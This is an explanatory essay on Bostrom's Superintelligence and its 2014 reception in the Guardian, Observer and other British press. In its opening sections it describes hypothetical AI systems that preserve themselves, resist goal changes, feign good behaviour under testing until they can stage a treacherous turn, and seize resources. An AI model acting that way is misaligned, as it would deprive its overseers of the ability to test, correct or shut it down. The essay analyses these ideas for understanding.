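# How the Guardian and the Observer received Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence in 2014

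## What did Superintelligence argue?

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, discusses how people might build machines far cleverer than themselves, what such machines might do, and how their makers could keep them under control. Oxford University Press published the book in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States that September. Bostrom was then a professor at Oxford and directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded there to study threats to humanity's long-term survival.

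The Guardian is a British daily newspaper, and in 2014 the Observer was its Sunday sister paper. The two shared a website, so Observer articles from that period have Guardian web addresses.

The Guardian reviewed Superintelligence two weeks after it came out. Readers need to know what Bostrom claimed before they can judge whether the Guardian and the Observer took the book as serious philosophy or as alarmism. Alarmism means raising more fear than the evidence supports, so an alarmist warning may still turn out to be true.

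### The argument

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), an early sketch of much of the same case, he pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is clever at only one thing. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

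Bostrom does not set out his central case formally. The philosopher John Danaher, who blogged his way through the book in July 2014, pieced the premises together in the series that includes *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014). With Bostrom's account of how such a machine might arrive put in front, and his practical conclusion at the end, the argument runs:

1. People can build machines of roughly human-level intelligence, though nobody knows when they will.
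2. An intelligence explosion could then turn human-level machines into a superintelligence.
3. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
4. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
5. Almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself and to acquire resources.
6. Human beings consist of usable matter, and they need a good deal more of it to stay alive.
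7. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that wipe people out.
8. So its makers need to know how to control it before they build it.

Bostrom seems surest of his opening premise, that human-level machines will come unless a global catastrophe intervenes. In *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, a review for philosophers, Thorn describes him as confident of this.

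The intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence as machines improve their own design or build better successors. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published nearly half a century before Bostrom's book. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

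Bostrom is more guarded, and spends a whole chapter on how fast the rise might be. He had already given a reason to expect speed in his 2003 paper. Getting from present technology to human level looks much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stretch might take days rather than years. Faster hardware alone could account for some of the speed, since a program that matches a human mind will outpace it as soon as it runs on a faster computer. The speed matters because a slow rise would give people time to notice trouble and correct it, and would presumably make it harder for any one machine to get far ahead of its rivals.

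Bostrom uses "decisive advantage" to mean a technological and material lead big enough for complete world domination. The publisher's description, on the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* page (2014), illustrates this with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. But Bostrom does not assume there will be a single winner, and a later chapter considers a world with several superintelligences, none of them dominant.

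Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and final goals as two independent axes on a graph. It is the claim most likely to strike a newcomer as wrong, since one might expect such a clever mind to see that covering the planet in machinery is stupid. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) answers this objection by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. Even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly without being able to grasp them. Good had guessed that the first such machine would resemble its makers, writing that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such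 as calculating the digits of pi, than one with humanlike values.

Although goals can vary so widely, Bostrom argues that some of a machine's behavior is predictable, because certain intermediate aims help with nearly any final goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. A machine has a reason to preserve itself, because it cannot finish its task if it no longer exists. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would not finish the task either. Better technology, matter and energy are also useful for most goals. He allows exceptions. For example, a machine among equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding, which is why the decisive advantage matters to the argument.

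Put together, these premises describe an existential risk: a risk of human extinction or of permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects.

### A machine with one sum to do

In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine has the single final goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

| What happens | The premise behind it |
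|---|---|
| Researchers build a very capable machine whose only goal is to settle the hypothesis. | High intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including one that leaves out human welfare. |
| The machine improves its own design and soon far outstrips the researchers. | An intelligence explosion can follow human-level machine intelligence. |
| It behaves helpfully while it is weak, so nobody switches it off. | Almost any goal gives a reason for self-preservation. |
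| It reaches a point where no government can stop it. | The first superintelligence can gain a decisive advantage. |
| It turns the solar system, the Earth included, into computing hardware. | More resources help with almost any goal, and people are made of those resources and live on them. |

Nothing in the right-hand column mentions hatred or rebellion. The machine is doing its sum.

Even with a proof, the machine might not stop. Bostrom gives the reason in discussing a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose this second machine scores 1 if it has met its goal and 0 if it has not, and is 99.9999 per cent sure that it has. Its expected score is 0.999999. If another round of checking and repair would raise the chance of success to 0.9999999, the expected score would rise by 0.0000009. Nothing else affects its score, so even that tiny gain is enough for it to build more hardware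 and check again.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with its model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. This does not refute Bostrom, whose story requires a machine with a decisive advantage and no other goal, but it shows that a machine can help settle the question without destroying the solar system. People checking a proof eventually stop because they have other uses for their time, which Bostrom's imagined machine does not.

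### The control problem

Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the task of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers would want. He sorts the possible solutions into two groups, capability control and motivation selection.

Capability control limits what a system can do. Its makers might "box" it, cutting it off from the physical world and from most channels of information, or fit tripwires that shut it down at signs of dangerous behaviour. Bostrom argues that testing a system in the box before releasing it is not a reliable further precaution, because any machine that sought release would have reason to behave well there, whatever its goal. A machine with a harmful goal could therefore cooperate until it was too strong to stop, which he calls the treacherous turn.

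Danaher found this plausible but troubling. If a dangerous machine would pass every test, then no number of passed tests could rule out the danger, and such a machine might already exist and be hiding its abilities. Danaher could not tell whether Bostrom accepted that consequence. It is a real weakness, since it means that ordinary testing largely can't check the claim. But the objection does not refute the premises, and it is mainly a reason to avoid great confidence in either direction.

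Motivation selection shapes what a system aims at, so that it would do no harm even if nothing restrained it. The aim is hard to write down. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a permanent grin. If it were forbidden to touch the facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom writes that the machine may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is the one in the code. He therefore explores indirect methods, in which the makers specify a process for working out good goals and the machine carries it out. The machine might, for instance, pursue what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be.

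Thorn agreed that limits alone may fail and that makers should combine them with work on the machine's goals. He also thought Bostrom had understated one difficulty. A machine with perfect goals could still do terrible damage if its beliefs about the world were badly wrong, and nobody has a precise account of when a belief is evident enough to reason from.

Bostrom opens the book with a fable about whether to learn how to control a superintelligence before building one, which Oxford University Press reprinted as *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014). Some sparrows, tired from nest-building, imagine having an owl to help them, look after their old and young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder, proposes sending scouts to find an owlet or an egg. Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow "with a fretful temperament", asks whether they should first learn how to tame an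 owl. Pastus answers that finding an egg will be hard enough and the taming can wait, and the flock leaves to search. The story ends with two or three birds staying behind to work on the problem, afraid that the others will return with an egg before they have solved it. Bostrom dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle, but he gives Pastus a fair point, since the birds who stay behind soon find that taming is extremely difficult, especially with no owl to practise on.

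In an interview for the Irish Times article *Is artificial intelligence the greatest threat to humankind?*, Bostrom said a saner world would hold off until it was certain it had solved the control problem, and then perhaps wait another couple of generations in case somebody spotted a flaw. He did not expect the actual world to wait. He saw no government regulation that would help at the time, and called for technical research instead.

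### When?

When The Irish Times asked Bostrom how long was left, he said, "Nobody knows." He wanted people to spread their expectations over a wide range of dates instead of thinking of a particular year. He did have some numbers from a survey that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, partly for use in the book.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) give the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote to 549 experts in four groups and received 170 replies. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked by what year respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, because some respondents named very distant years. Twenty-eight respondents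 said the chance would never reach 90 per cent.

The sample leaned towards people who already took the prospect seriously. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on human-level AI and its risks that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted in Oxford. But "by mid-century" also holds for the 29 respondents from among the hundred most-cited researchers in the field, whose median year for even odds of human-level AI was 2050.

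The survey gives less support to a sudden intelligence explosion. Respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level, and 75 per cent that they would do so within thirty years. The most-cited researchers gave lower medians of 5 and 50 per cent. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average, compared with 18 per cent for the whole sample.

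### What a short review could lose

A newspaper article has to settle quickly on what media researchers call a frame, a way of selecting and presenting an issue that suggests what the problem is, who causes it and what to do. In doing so, it can easily drop the word "if". The Irish Times introduced its interview by saying that serious thinkers now regarded the rise of the machines as "not a matter of if, but when". That is close to Bostrom's view of human-level intelligence, but the catastrophe depends on five further conditions: that superintelligence follows quickly, that one machine pulls ahead, that its goal leaves people out, that it pursues the goal to the point of killing them, and that every attempt at control fails. If each had an even chance once the ones before it had come true (made-up odds, for illustration), the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. Someone could find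 every step quite believable and still expect things to turn out well, yet might also agree with Thorn that, with so much at stake and the odds so hard to estimate, the warning deserves serious attention.

A reviewer could still reasonably find the book alarming. In it, Bostrom calls existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and on publication day he told the Oxford Martin School that superintelligence was "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced".

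Leaving out the "if" in Bostrom's argument exaggerates the danger, while picturing a malicious machine, familiar to newspaper readers from films, mistakes what the danger is. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, steered readers away from the "evil robot overlord" and towards a superintelligence whose only goal is to make more paper clips. The distinction affects what anyone would do about the danger. No sane engineer would build a malicious machine, but Bostrom argued that sane, well-meaning engineers could build a dangerous one because it would do exactly what they wrote down.

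## What did the Guardian's review say, and was it fair to the book?

The Guardian published Caspar Henderson's review on 17 July 2014. It covered both *Superintelligence* and *A Rough Ride to the Future* by the scientist James Lovelock. This account of the review is second-hand, based on an encyclopedia entry about Bostrom's book that quotes three short passages from Henderson and paraphrases a fourth.

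According to that entry, Henderson wrote that even the most sophisticated machines so far were intelligent "in only a limited sense", and that expectations of AI soon overtaking people "were first dashed in the 1960s". But Henderson partly agreed with Bostrom, writing that "one would be ill-advised to dismiss the possibility altogether". The entry also cites the review as its source that some of Bostrom's colleagues thought nuclear war and the prospect of weapons made with nanotechnology or biotechnology were greater threats than superintelligence.

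These points are fair to the book, and Bostrom could have accepted most of them. But they are mainly about when superintelligence might arrive and how it ranks among other dangers. A reader could accept them all and still agree with Bostrom that such a machine would be hard to control.

### Failed forecasts and limited machines

Bostrom didn't name a year for human-level AI. Many such predictions have failed, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who makes one. Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, found serious flaws in most of the book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, but he noted that Bostrom neither says when he expects a superintelligence nor commits to a probability. Davis guessed from the tone that Bostrom thought it at least as likely as not. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*,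 quotes the book's own summary of expert opinion, which is that human-level machines have "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century" and some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later.

The failed forecasts of the 1960s are some evidence against "fairly sizeable", because leading researchers made some of them and Bostrom's summary relies on the opinions of their successors. But forecasters can also underestimate progress. When the book came out, the prediction was that a machine would need another decade to beat the best human player at the board game Go. In *Artificial intelligence*, an interview with Bostrom for the Financial Times, John Thornhill (2016) pointed out that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had done it in less than two years.

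AlphaGo was intelligent only in Henderson's limited sense, since it only played Go. General-purpose AI has since gone well beyond that. Claude, which was not built just for mathematics, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Williams reported.

Henderson was right about the machines of 2014, though. Their limits were evidence about how long people had to prepare, but hardly about whether a far more capable machine would stay under control. A critic could fairly argue that research on control was premature in 2014, because it is hard to practise controlling a machine that does not yet exist. Bostrom feared waiting too long. He told Thornhill that it would be a "stupid place to be" if people reached the brink of human-level AI and found it was too late to do anything about control.

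Brundage complained that the media often got this point wrong. He wrote that numerous opinion pieces had tried to debunk the worries of Bostrom's admirers by listing what current AI could not do, missing the claim that keeping superintelligent machines safe is hard enough to justify serious research now, even if the machines are decades away. His examples came from Gigaom and Business Insider, and he did not mention the Guardian. Henderson also noted the limits of existing machines but drew a milder conclusion, so the complaint applies to him only in part, if at all.

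### Nuclear war and other threats

Two years later, Thornhill came across a similar ranking of threats from an Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom and did not want to criticise him publicly. The academic said runaway superintelligence "would not even be in the top 10" and called it "a second half of the 21st century problem", so this disagreement is also partly about timing.

A ranking only compares threats with each other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that nuclear war had a 3 per cent chance of ending civilisation this century and superintelligence had a 2 per cent chance. Bostrom's colleagues would be right about the order, and he would still have a strong case for working on superintelligence.

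How people rank dangers also depends on the kind of loss they are comparing. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave survivors who rebuild. Bostrom told Thornhill that his institute studied a different kind of loss, one that had never happened: "we have never, so far, permanently destroyed the entire future." Two people could agree about the likely death toll of each danger but disagree about which was worse by that standard.

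The ranking does weaken one of Bostrom's claims. He calls steering AI towards a good outcome the "essential task of our age", which is hard to accept if several other dangers are greater. Bostrom told Thornhill that some of the work he recommends makes sense whether the risk is 1 per cent or 80 per cent. That may well be true, but at 1 per cent the same money and mathematicians might do more good elsewhere. Brundage, who admired the book, thought Bostrom had shown that an intelligence explosion was worth researching, but "not necessarily" that it was the essential task.

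### The other British reviews

Critics at three other British papers reviewed the book that summer and agreed with Henderson that the subject deserved attention. The same encyclopedia entry summarises their reviews, and the online bookseller NHBS quotes from them on its page for the book.

Clive Cookson, science editor of the Financial Times, seems to have been the most persuaded. In his review of 13 July, he judged the risk large enough that society should start thinking immediately about how to give future machines good values. He complained that the prose "sometimes veers into opaque language" and shows that Bostrom is a philosophy professor. In the extract at NHBS, the Financial Times calls the problem "a research challenge worthy of the next generation's best mathematical talent". Bostrom says this nearly word for word in a passage that Davis quotes, so some of the paper's apparent praise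 is the book's own language.

The Economist's review of 9 August was cooler. The reviewer said Bostrom had to spend much of the book on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture", but still found it valuable, because introducing a second intelligent species would change so much that the idea deserved hard thinking, "even if the prospect of actually doing so seems remote". This is close to Henderson's position. The extract NHBS shows shoppers stops just before the words about remoteness, so it includes the praise but omits the doubt.

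Tom Chivers, in the Telegraph on 10 August, found the book difficult but rewarding. NHBS quotes the Sunday Telegraph, presumably from the same review, as calling it "a damn hard read", though the publisher's description on the same page says "the writing is so lucid that it somehow makes it all seem easy". Chivers later wrote his own book on the subject, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, which Steven Poole reviewed for the Spectator.

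The science writer Brian Clegg, who reviewed *Superintelligence* for a popular science book website, would have agreed with Chivers about the prose. He thought the first few chapters were for everyone but the rest read like a textbook. He also called the book a "magnificent conception" and wanted it on every undergraduate philosophy course.

### A more detailed objection

Henderson's known objections are general ones that a newspaper reader could have raised without reading the book. In his critique of 23 October 2014, Davis addressed the book's argument directly. He thought the opening chapters were the best survey he had seen of the routes to superhuman intelligence, but he rejected much of the argument Bostrom based on them. Rob Bensinger replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the control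 problem. Bensinger worked at MIRI, so he was defending his employer's assumptions as well as Bostrom's.

Davis first objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can rise almost without limit. Bostrom's account of the intelligence explosion uses this relation:

*rate of growth in intelligence = effort put into improving it ÷ difficulty of improving it*

Suppose the machine improves itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the effort going into further improvement. If the difficulty of improving it stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also doubles each time, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady pace, with no explosion. Davis thought that the expectation of a rapid rise depended heavily on reducing intelligence to a single number.

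Bensinger replied that Bostrom offers his equations "for illustration only" and says that intelligence has many dimensions. He preferred a version of the argument that doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, that machine may be able to build an even better one, and other reasoning skills may improve along with programming. This answers the complaint about the single number, but it doesn't settle how hard each further step would be. Bensinger himself said it was an open question whether the improvements would accelerate or keep stalling, and whether they would spread to other abilities.

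The sceptics had good arguments here. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI might one day hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, which could also explain why whales, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. Clegg doubted that even one of the million cleverest people alive could design an ultra-powerful computer at component level. His point is stronger against people who assume that general cleverness includes that skill than against the original argument of I. J. Good, who assumed a machine that is also better than people at designing computers.

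Davis then questioned whether greater intelligence would lead to power. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant's much larger brain has not given it control of the planet. He also did not think that speed alone would make a machine superintelligent, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do everything the faster one does, given ten times as long.

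Bensinger's answer to the point about speed is the best part of his reply. He argued that saving time is what would make such a machine dangerous. A machine that thought a million times faster than a human scientist would get through about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. He admitted that thinking is not always what slows science down. If a discovery requires a particle accelerator, somebody has to build one first, which would give people more time to notice what the machine was doing. This concession is substantial because how suddenly a machine could gain a decisive advantage depends on how much of the work it can do by thinking alone.

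Davis and Bostrom disagreed most sharply about ethics. Bostrom argues that human values are very hard to put into code, but Davis thought that understanding ordinary human morality was "one of the easier problems facing AI". He reasoned that a machine able to manipulate people, as Bostrom supposes, would need to know what they consider moral. Davis saw no technical obstacle to making a machine with that knowledge behave accordingly. He suggested that its makers choose some admirable people who are now dead, so that the machine cannot manipulate their preferences, and instruct it not to do anything most of them would seriously have disapproved of.

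Bensinger objected that a machine could understand morality without being moved by it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. He also saw a timing problem in Davis's proposal. If the makers write the rule before the machine is clever, they have to define "disapprove" in code themselves, but if they wait until it can work out the meaning, they need some other reason to trust it in the meantime. A failure in ethics might not limit the machine's abilities as a failure in programming would, so developers could build a powerful machine without having solved ethics.

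This reply shows that Davis was too quick to assume that a machine that understands people would obey them, but it does not show that the difficulty is as great as Bostrom thought. An instruction that relies on a machine's understanding of people is still far more promising than one that tries to define human happiness in terms of facial muscles.

Davis also wanted every machine to have an off switch that it could not block, and suggested hiding a device inside a robot that would cut its power or set off a small grenade. Clegg, too, thought that Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Either method might stop a machine that was openly misbehaving, but in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the machine gives nobody a reason to switch it off until it is too late. Blowing up one robot also does nothing about a copy of its program somewhere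 else.

Davis still agreed that a general artificial intelligence could be dangerous. He did not object to restrictions that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, in the spirit of the Asilomar guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which was more than Bostrom was asking for. But he did not expect such restrictions to affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future.

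## Where else did the book and its ideas appear in the two papers in 2014?

Henderson's review is the only 2014 article in either paper that certainly discussed *Superintelligence*. The papers' shared website carried many more articles on the book's themes, some months before the book came out.

In *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, Sean Jones (2015) examined a year of this coverage for a master's degree at the University of Alberta. He searched the websites of four newspapers for the exact phrase "Artificial Intelligence" and collected the articles from 2014. He did not search for "AI" because it would have returned too many unrelated results. He replaced BBC News, his first choice for Britain, with the Guardian so that all four sources would be newspapers. Over three rounds of reading, he removed obituaries, film listings and passing mentions. He called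 the remaining articles, which argued at length about the good or harm that AI might do, "content rich".

| Newspaper | Articles found | Content rich | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| The Toronto Star | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| The Sydney Morning Herald | 114 | 34 | 30% |
| The New York Times | 130 | 28 | 22% |
| All four | 340 | 105 | 31% |

Half of the articles on the Guardian's site that used the phrase contained a real argument about AI. The gap between the papers exists partly because the New York Times total includes film reviews and reports on IBM's finances.

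"Content rich" also covers many articles that have nothing to do with Bostrom. Jones lists all 68 Guardian articles in an appendix and stars those he studied in detail (33, one fewer than in his table). The starred articles include one about Facebook's plan to scrap the drunken selfie and one about a Japanese science fiction prize that accepts entries from aliens. Judging by the titles, about ten of the starred articles discuss machines that might overtake or endanger people, and six of those appeared after the book.

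Neither Bostrom nor *Superintelligence* appears in any of the 68 titles. Jones gives only titles and dates, so the list doesn't show whether an article mentioned the book in its text. Henderson's review is missing. The list has two items for 14 July, on role-playing games and toy racing cars, and then nothing until 30 July. A search for the exact phrase would miss a review that used only "AI" or "superintelligence", though that may not be why Henderson's is missing.

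The list is even less help with the Observer, because Jones labels every article "The Guardian UK". Four of the articles have Sunday dates, and one of those, "Artificial Intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein monster" (10 August), is on Bostrom's subject. It may have come from the Observer, but the date doesn't confirm this, since a website can publish a Sunday paper's articles on Saturday and a daily paper's on Sunday. No Observer review of the book from 2014 has been found, though one may exist.

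One Observer columnist took up Bostrom's argument soon afterwards, not in the paper but on the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In his answer, *When I Say "Bruno Latour" I Don't Mean "Banana Till"*, Naughton (2015) called existing software "pathetic stuff" next to the assistant he wanted. But he also agreed with Bostrom that the train of machine intelligence "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". He evidently saw no conflict between finding existing machines stupid and worrying about later ones.

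### Before the book

The Guardian's readers had met the idea of machines overtaking people months before Bostrom's book, in two articles of 22 February. One was headlined "Are the robots about to rise? Google's new director of engineering thinks so…" The director was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. The other article gave 2029 as the year when robots "will have the power to outsmart their makers". Bostrom avoided such dates. Kurzweil was also much more cheerful about the prospect, and Jones contrasts Kurzweil's hopes of extraordinary growth with Bostrom's warnings.

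The site published more about a chatbot in June than it did about superintelligence all year. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old boy named Eugene Goostman, and its supporters announced that it had passed the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a program. Nine of the 68 titles are about this event. On the first day, the site published both the announcement and a report that scientists disputed it, and two days later it published an article calling the claim "nonsense".

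### The paperclip apocalypse

The article closest to Bostrom's own examples is a Guardian feature of 30 August, *The scientific A-Team saving the world from killer viruses, rogue AI* (2014), whose full headline ended with "and the paperclip apocalypse". It was about the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. The introduction joked that they did not look like superheroes from *Guardians of the Galaxy*, but added that they "may be all that stands between us and global catastrophe". When the centre was set up, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies, according to Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press.

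The paperclips come from a thought experiment that Bostrom had used since 2003, in which the owners of a factory give a superintelligent machine the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. At first it runs the production line better than any manager could. But it could make more paperclips with more metal and energy, and fewer if it were switched off, so it behaves like the machine asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, in this case turning the Earth, people included, into paperclips and the machinery for making them.

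Bostrom could have chosen almost any product, but paperclips suit his example because nobody would think of them as dangerous, so the catastrophe cannot come from a wicked goal. An article on the Oxford Martin School website quotes his summary of how the danger grows: "when dumb, smarter is safer; when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A clumsy factory robot becomes safer as it learns not to hit people. But once a machine can outwit the people in charge of it, more intelligence also makes it better at evading their control.

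According to Chen, Bostrom also thought people were wrong to picture superintelligent machines as "particularly clever math nerds". A person like that who took over the world's metal supply to make paperclips would presumably get bored eventually or notice that everyone was upset, but the imagined machine has no reason to care about either.

The Guardian's headline leaves out most of this. It lists "rogue AI" and "the paperclip apocalypse" as separate dangers, although the paperclip machine is an illustration of what could go wrong with AI. "Rogue" also suggests that the machine disobeys, but Bostrom's machine does what its makers told it to do. Next to killer viruses, which exist, the paperclips look like a silly forecast, but Bostrom meant the example as an aid to thinking about goals.

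### Elon Musk makes it news

Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had voiced worries about AI in public before the book came out. In June he told the American channel CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, Vicarious and DeepMind, mainly to keep an eye on the technology, and he brought up the film *The Terminator* himself. The Guardian reported this on 18 June under the headline "Elon Musk says he invested in DeepMind over 'Terminator' fears". The report therefore belongs with the articles that only share the book's themes.

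Musk's link with the book came on 3 August, when he recommended it on Twitter. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The tweet gave news sites a reason to mention a difficult work of philosophy, but they did not necessarily describe it well. IBTimes' *Elon Musk*, a report on the tweet, said that the book "involves a robot uprising", which does not seem to be part of Bostrom's argument.

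That October, Musk spoke to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "If I had to guess", he said, AI was "probably" the biggest existential threat. He was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, and he compared the makers of AI to a man in a story who summons a demon, sure that he can control it with a pentagram and holy water. The comparison is lurid, but it concerns the control problem and so is closer to Bostrom's argument than the Terminator is. The Guardian left out both of Musk's qualifications in its headline of 27 October, "Elon Musk: artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat".

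Jones lists and stars both of the Guardian's Musk reports, though neither title mentions the book. When CSER quoted Musk's MIT remarks, it recalled that he had already made headlines by tweeting about *Superintelligence*. It also noted that he had joined its advisory board several months earlier. The Guardian's August feature and October report were therefore about people with ties to the same small research centre, so they don't count as two independent warnings.

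### Did the coverage close down debate?

Jones thought that news coverage of AI in 2014 shut down debate. He based this on three frames he found across the four newspapers, which he called competition, nature and artifice.

The competition frame presents AI as a contest between the West and China, workers and robots, or technology companies and everyone else. Jones found it the most common frame, and noticed that journalists used the language of war even when writing about jobs. One of his examples is a sentence from the Guardian of 29 November: "Already, the first casualties are starting to become clear." This frame implies that the remedy is to get the best technology before a rival does. Bostrom advised nearly the opposite. He wanted the makers of a superintelligence to wait until they knew how to control it.

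Articles in the nature frame are about whether intelligent machines have a place in the natural order. They cover driverless cars, robot carers and people who fall in love with software. Jones observed that these articles tend to start with what machines can already do and leave the machines' limits until near the end, which gives an impression of rapid progress.

In the artifice frame, journalists explain AI through films, magic and religion. Jones had trouble finding any article that did not refer to a film in its text or pictures. He found no references to a friendly fictional AI, although *Big Hero 6*, which has one, came out that year.

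He charges that the coverage supports both hostility to technology and techno-determinism, the belief that technology develops under its own momentum and people can only adapt. Someone who held both views would think that AI was bad and that nothing could be done about it, which leaves little to discuss. They would also be poorly prepared for Bostrom's book, which is largely about what people could still do.

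But the study is weak evidence that the Guardian encouraged this. Jones pooled the four papers and did not count how many articles used each frame, so we can't tell whether the Guardian was typical. He sorted the articles alone and accepted that another reader might reach different conclusions. Much of his case also rests on headlines and single sentences, which can mislead out of context.

Jones presents the Kurzweil headline, for example, as a sign that people now saw technology companies as a threat, yet the man in the headline was one of the best-known optimists about AI. He also quotes a warning from the August feature that the quicker a "bad guy" is, the more ground the "good guys" will lose, which he thinks echoes the nuclear arms race. The feature was about viruses as well as AI, and Jones does not say which the warning referred to. He cites a Guardian article of 9 June as an example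 of journalists treating AI as trickery, but its writer had called the winners of Turing tests "the least scary output of artificial intelligence research", which sounds more like an attempt to reassure people.

Judging by the titles, the debate wasn't closed either. A week after Musk's tweet, the site published the article that ruled out a Frankenstein monster. On 3 December it published "Why we must not stall technological progress, despite its threat to humanity", and a week later it reported that Google's Eric Schmidt thought worries about AI were normal but "misguided". Jones starred all three, so he had read them closely.

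Jones also holds journalists mostly responsible for the framing. They chose what to quote, but Musk himself brought up both the Terminator and the demon. Jones goes well beyond his evidence when he writes that the reader is "forced to adopt an anti-technology view", because he studied articles and didn't ask readers what they thought.

His point about imagery is much stronger. Even the headline meant to reassure readers mentioned Frankenstein. People argued both sides in the Guardian, but they kept returning to monsters, and reassurance about monsters did not address the problem of the paperclip machine.

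### What keyword searches miss

Nerlich covered a longer period than Jones. In June 2023 she searched a newspaper database for articles containing "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and found about 200 in British papers since 2007. For 2014 she singles out an article in the Independent by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. She then mentions Bostrom's book, which she says was "reviewed in later years".

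The Guardian reviewed *Superintelligence* two weeks after publication, and three other British papers had done so by 10 August. Nerlich most likely missed these reviews by searching for "existential risk", which would not have found a review that described the danger in other words. Even the Guardian's October headline about Musk would not match, because it has "existential threat". Jones's search found that headline but missed the Guardian's review. Readers at the time could find the review more easily through *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter that linked to it and several others.

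Anyone looking for a lost Observer article should therefore search for Bostrom's name and the book's title as well as the subject. Finding nothing by subject alone is weak evidence that the paper ignored the book.

Later research shows that 2014 came early in the growth of press coverage of AI. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to sort 3,098 articles published between 2010 and May 2021, of which 1,249 came from the Guardian. Across the four outlets they studied, the number of articles on AI nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and peaked in 2018. The range of subjects widened quickly between 2013 and 2014. Before then, journalists had mostly treated AI as a research topic or an idea from popular culture, and few wrote about regulating it until after 2015.

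Nguyen and Hekman also found that the coverage grew more critical over the years. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, cites one study in which American coverage became more negative between 2009 and 2018, but a larger one in which British and American coverage became more positive between 1980 and 2020. She also objects that some researchers, including Nguyen and Hekman, describe lists of topics as frames.

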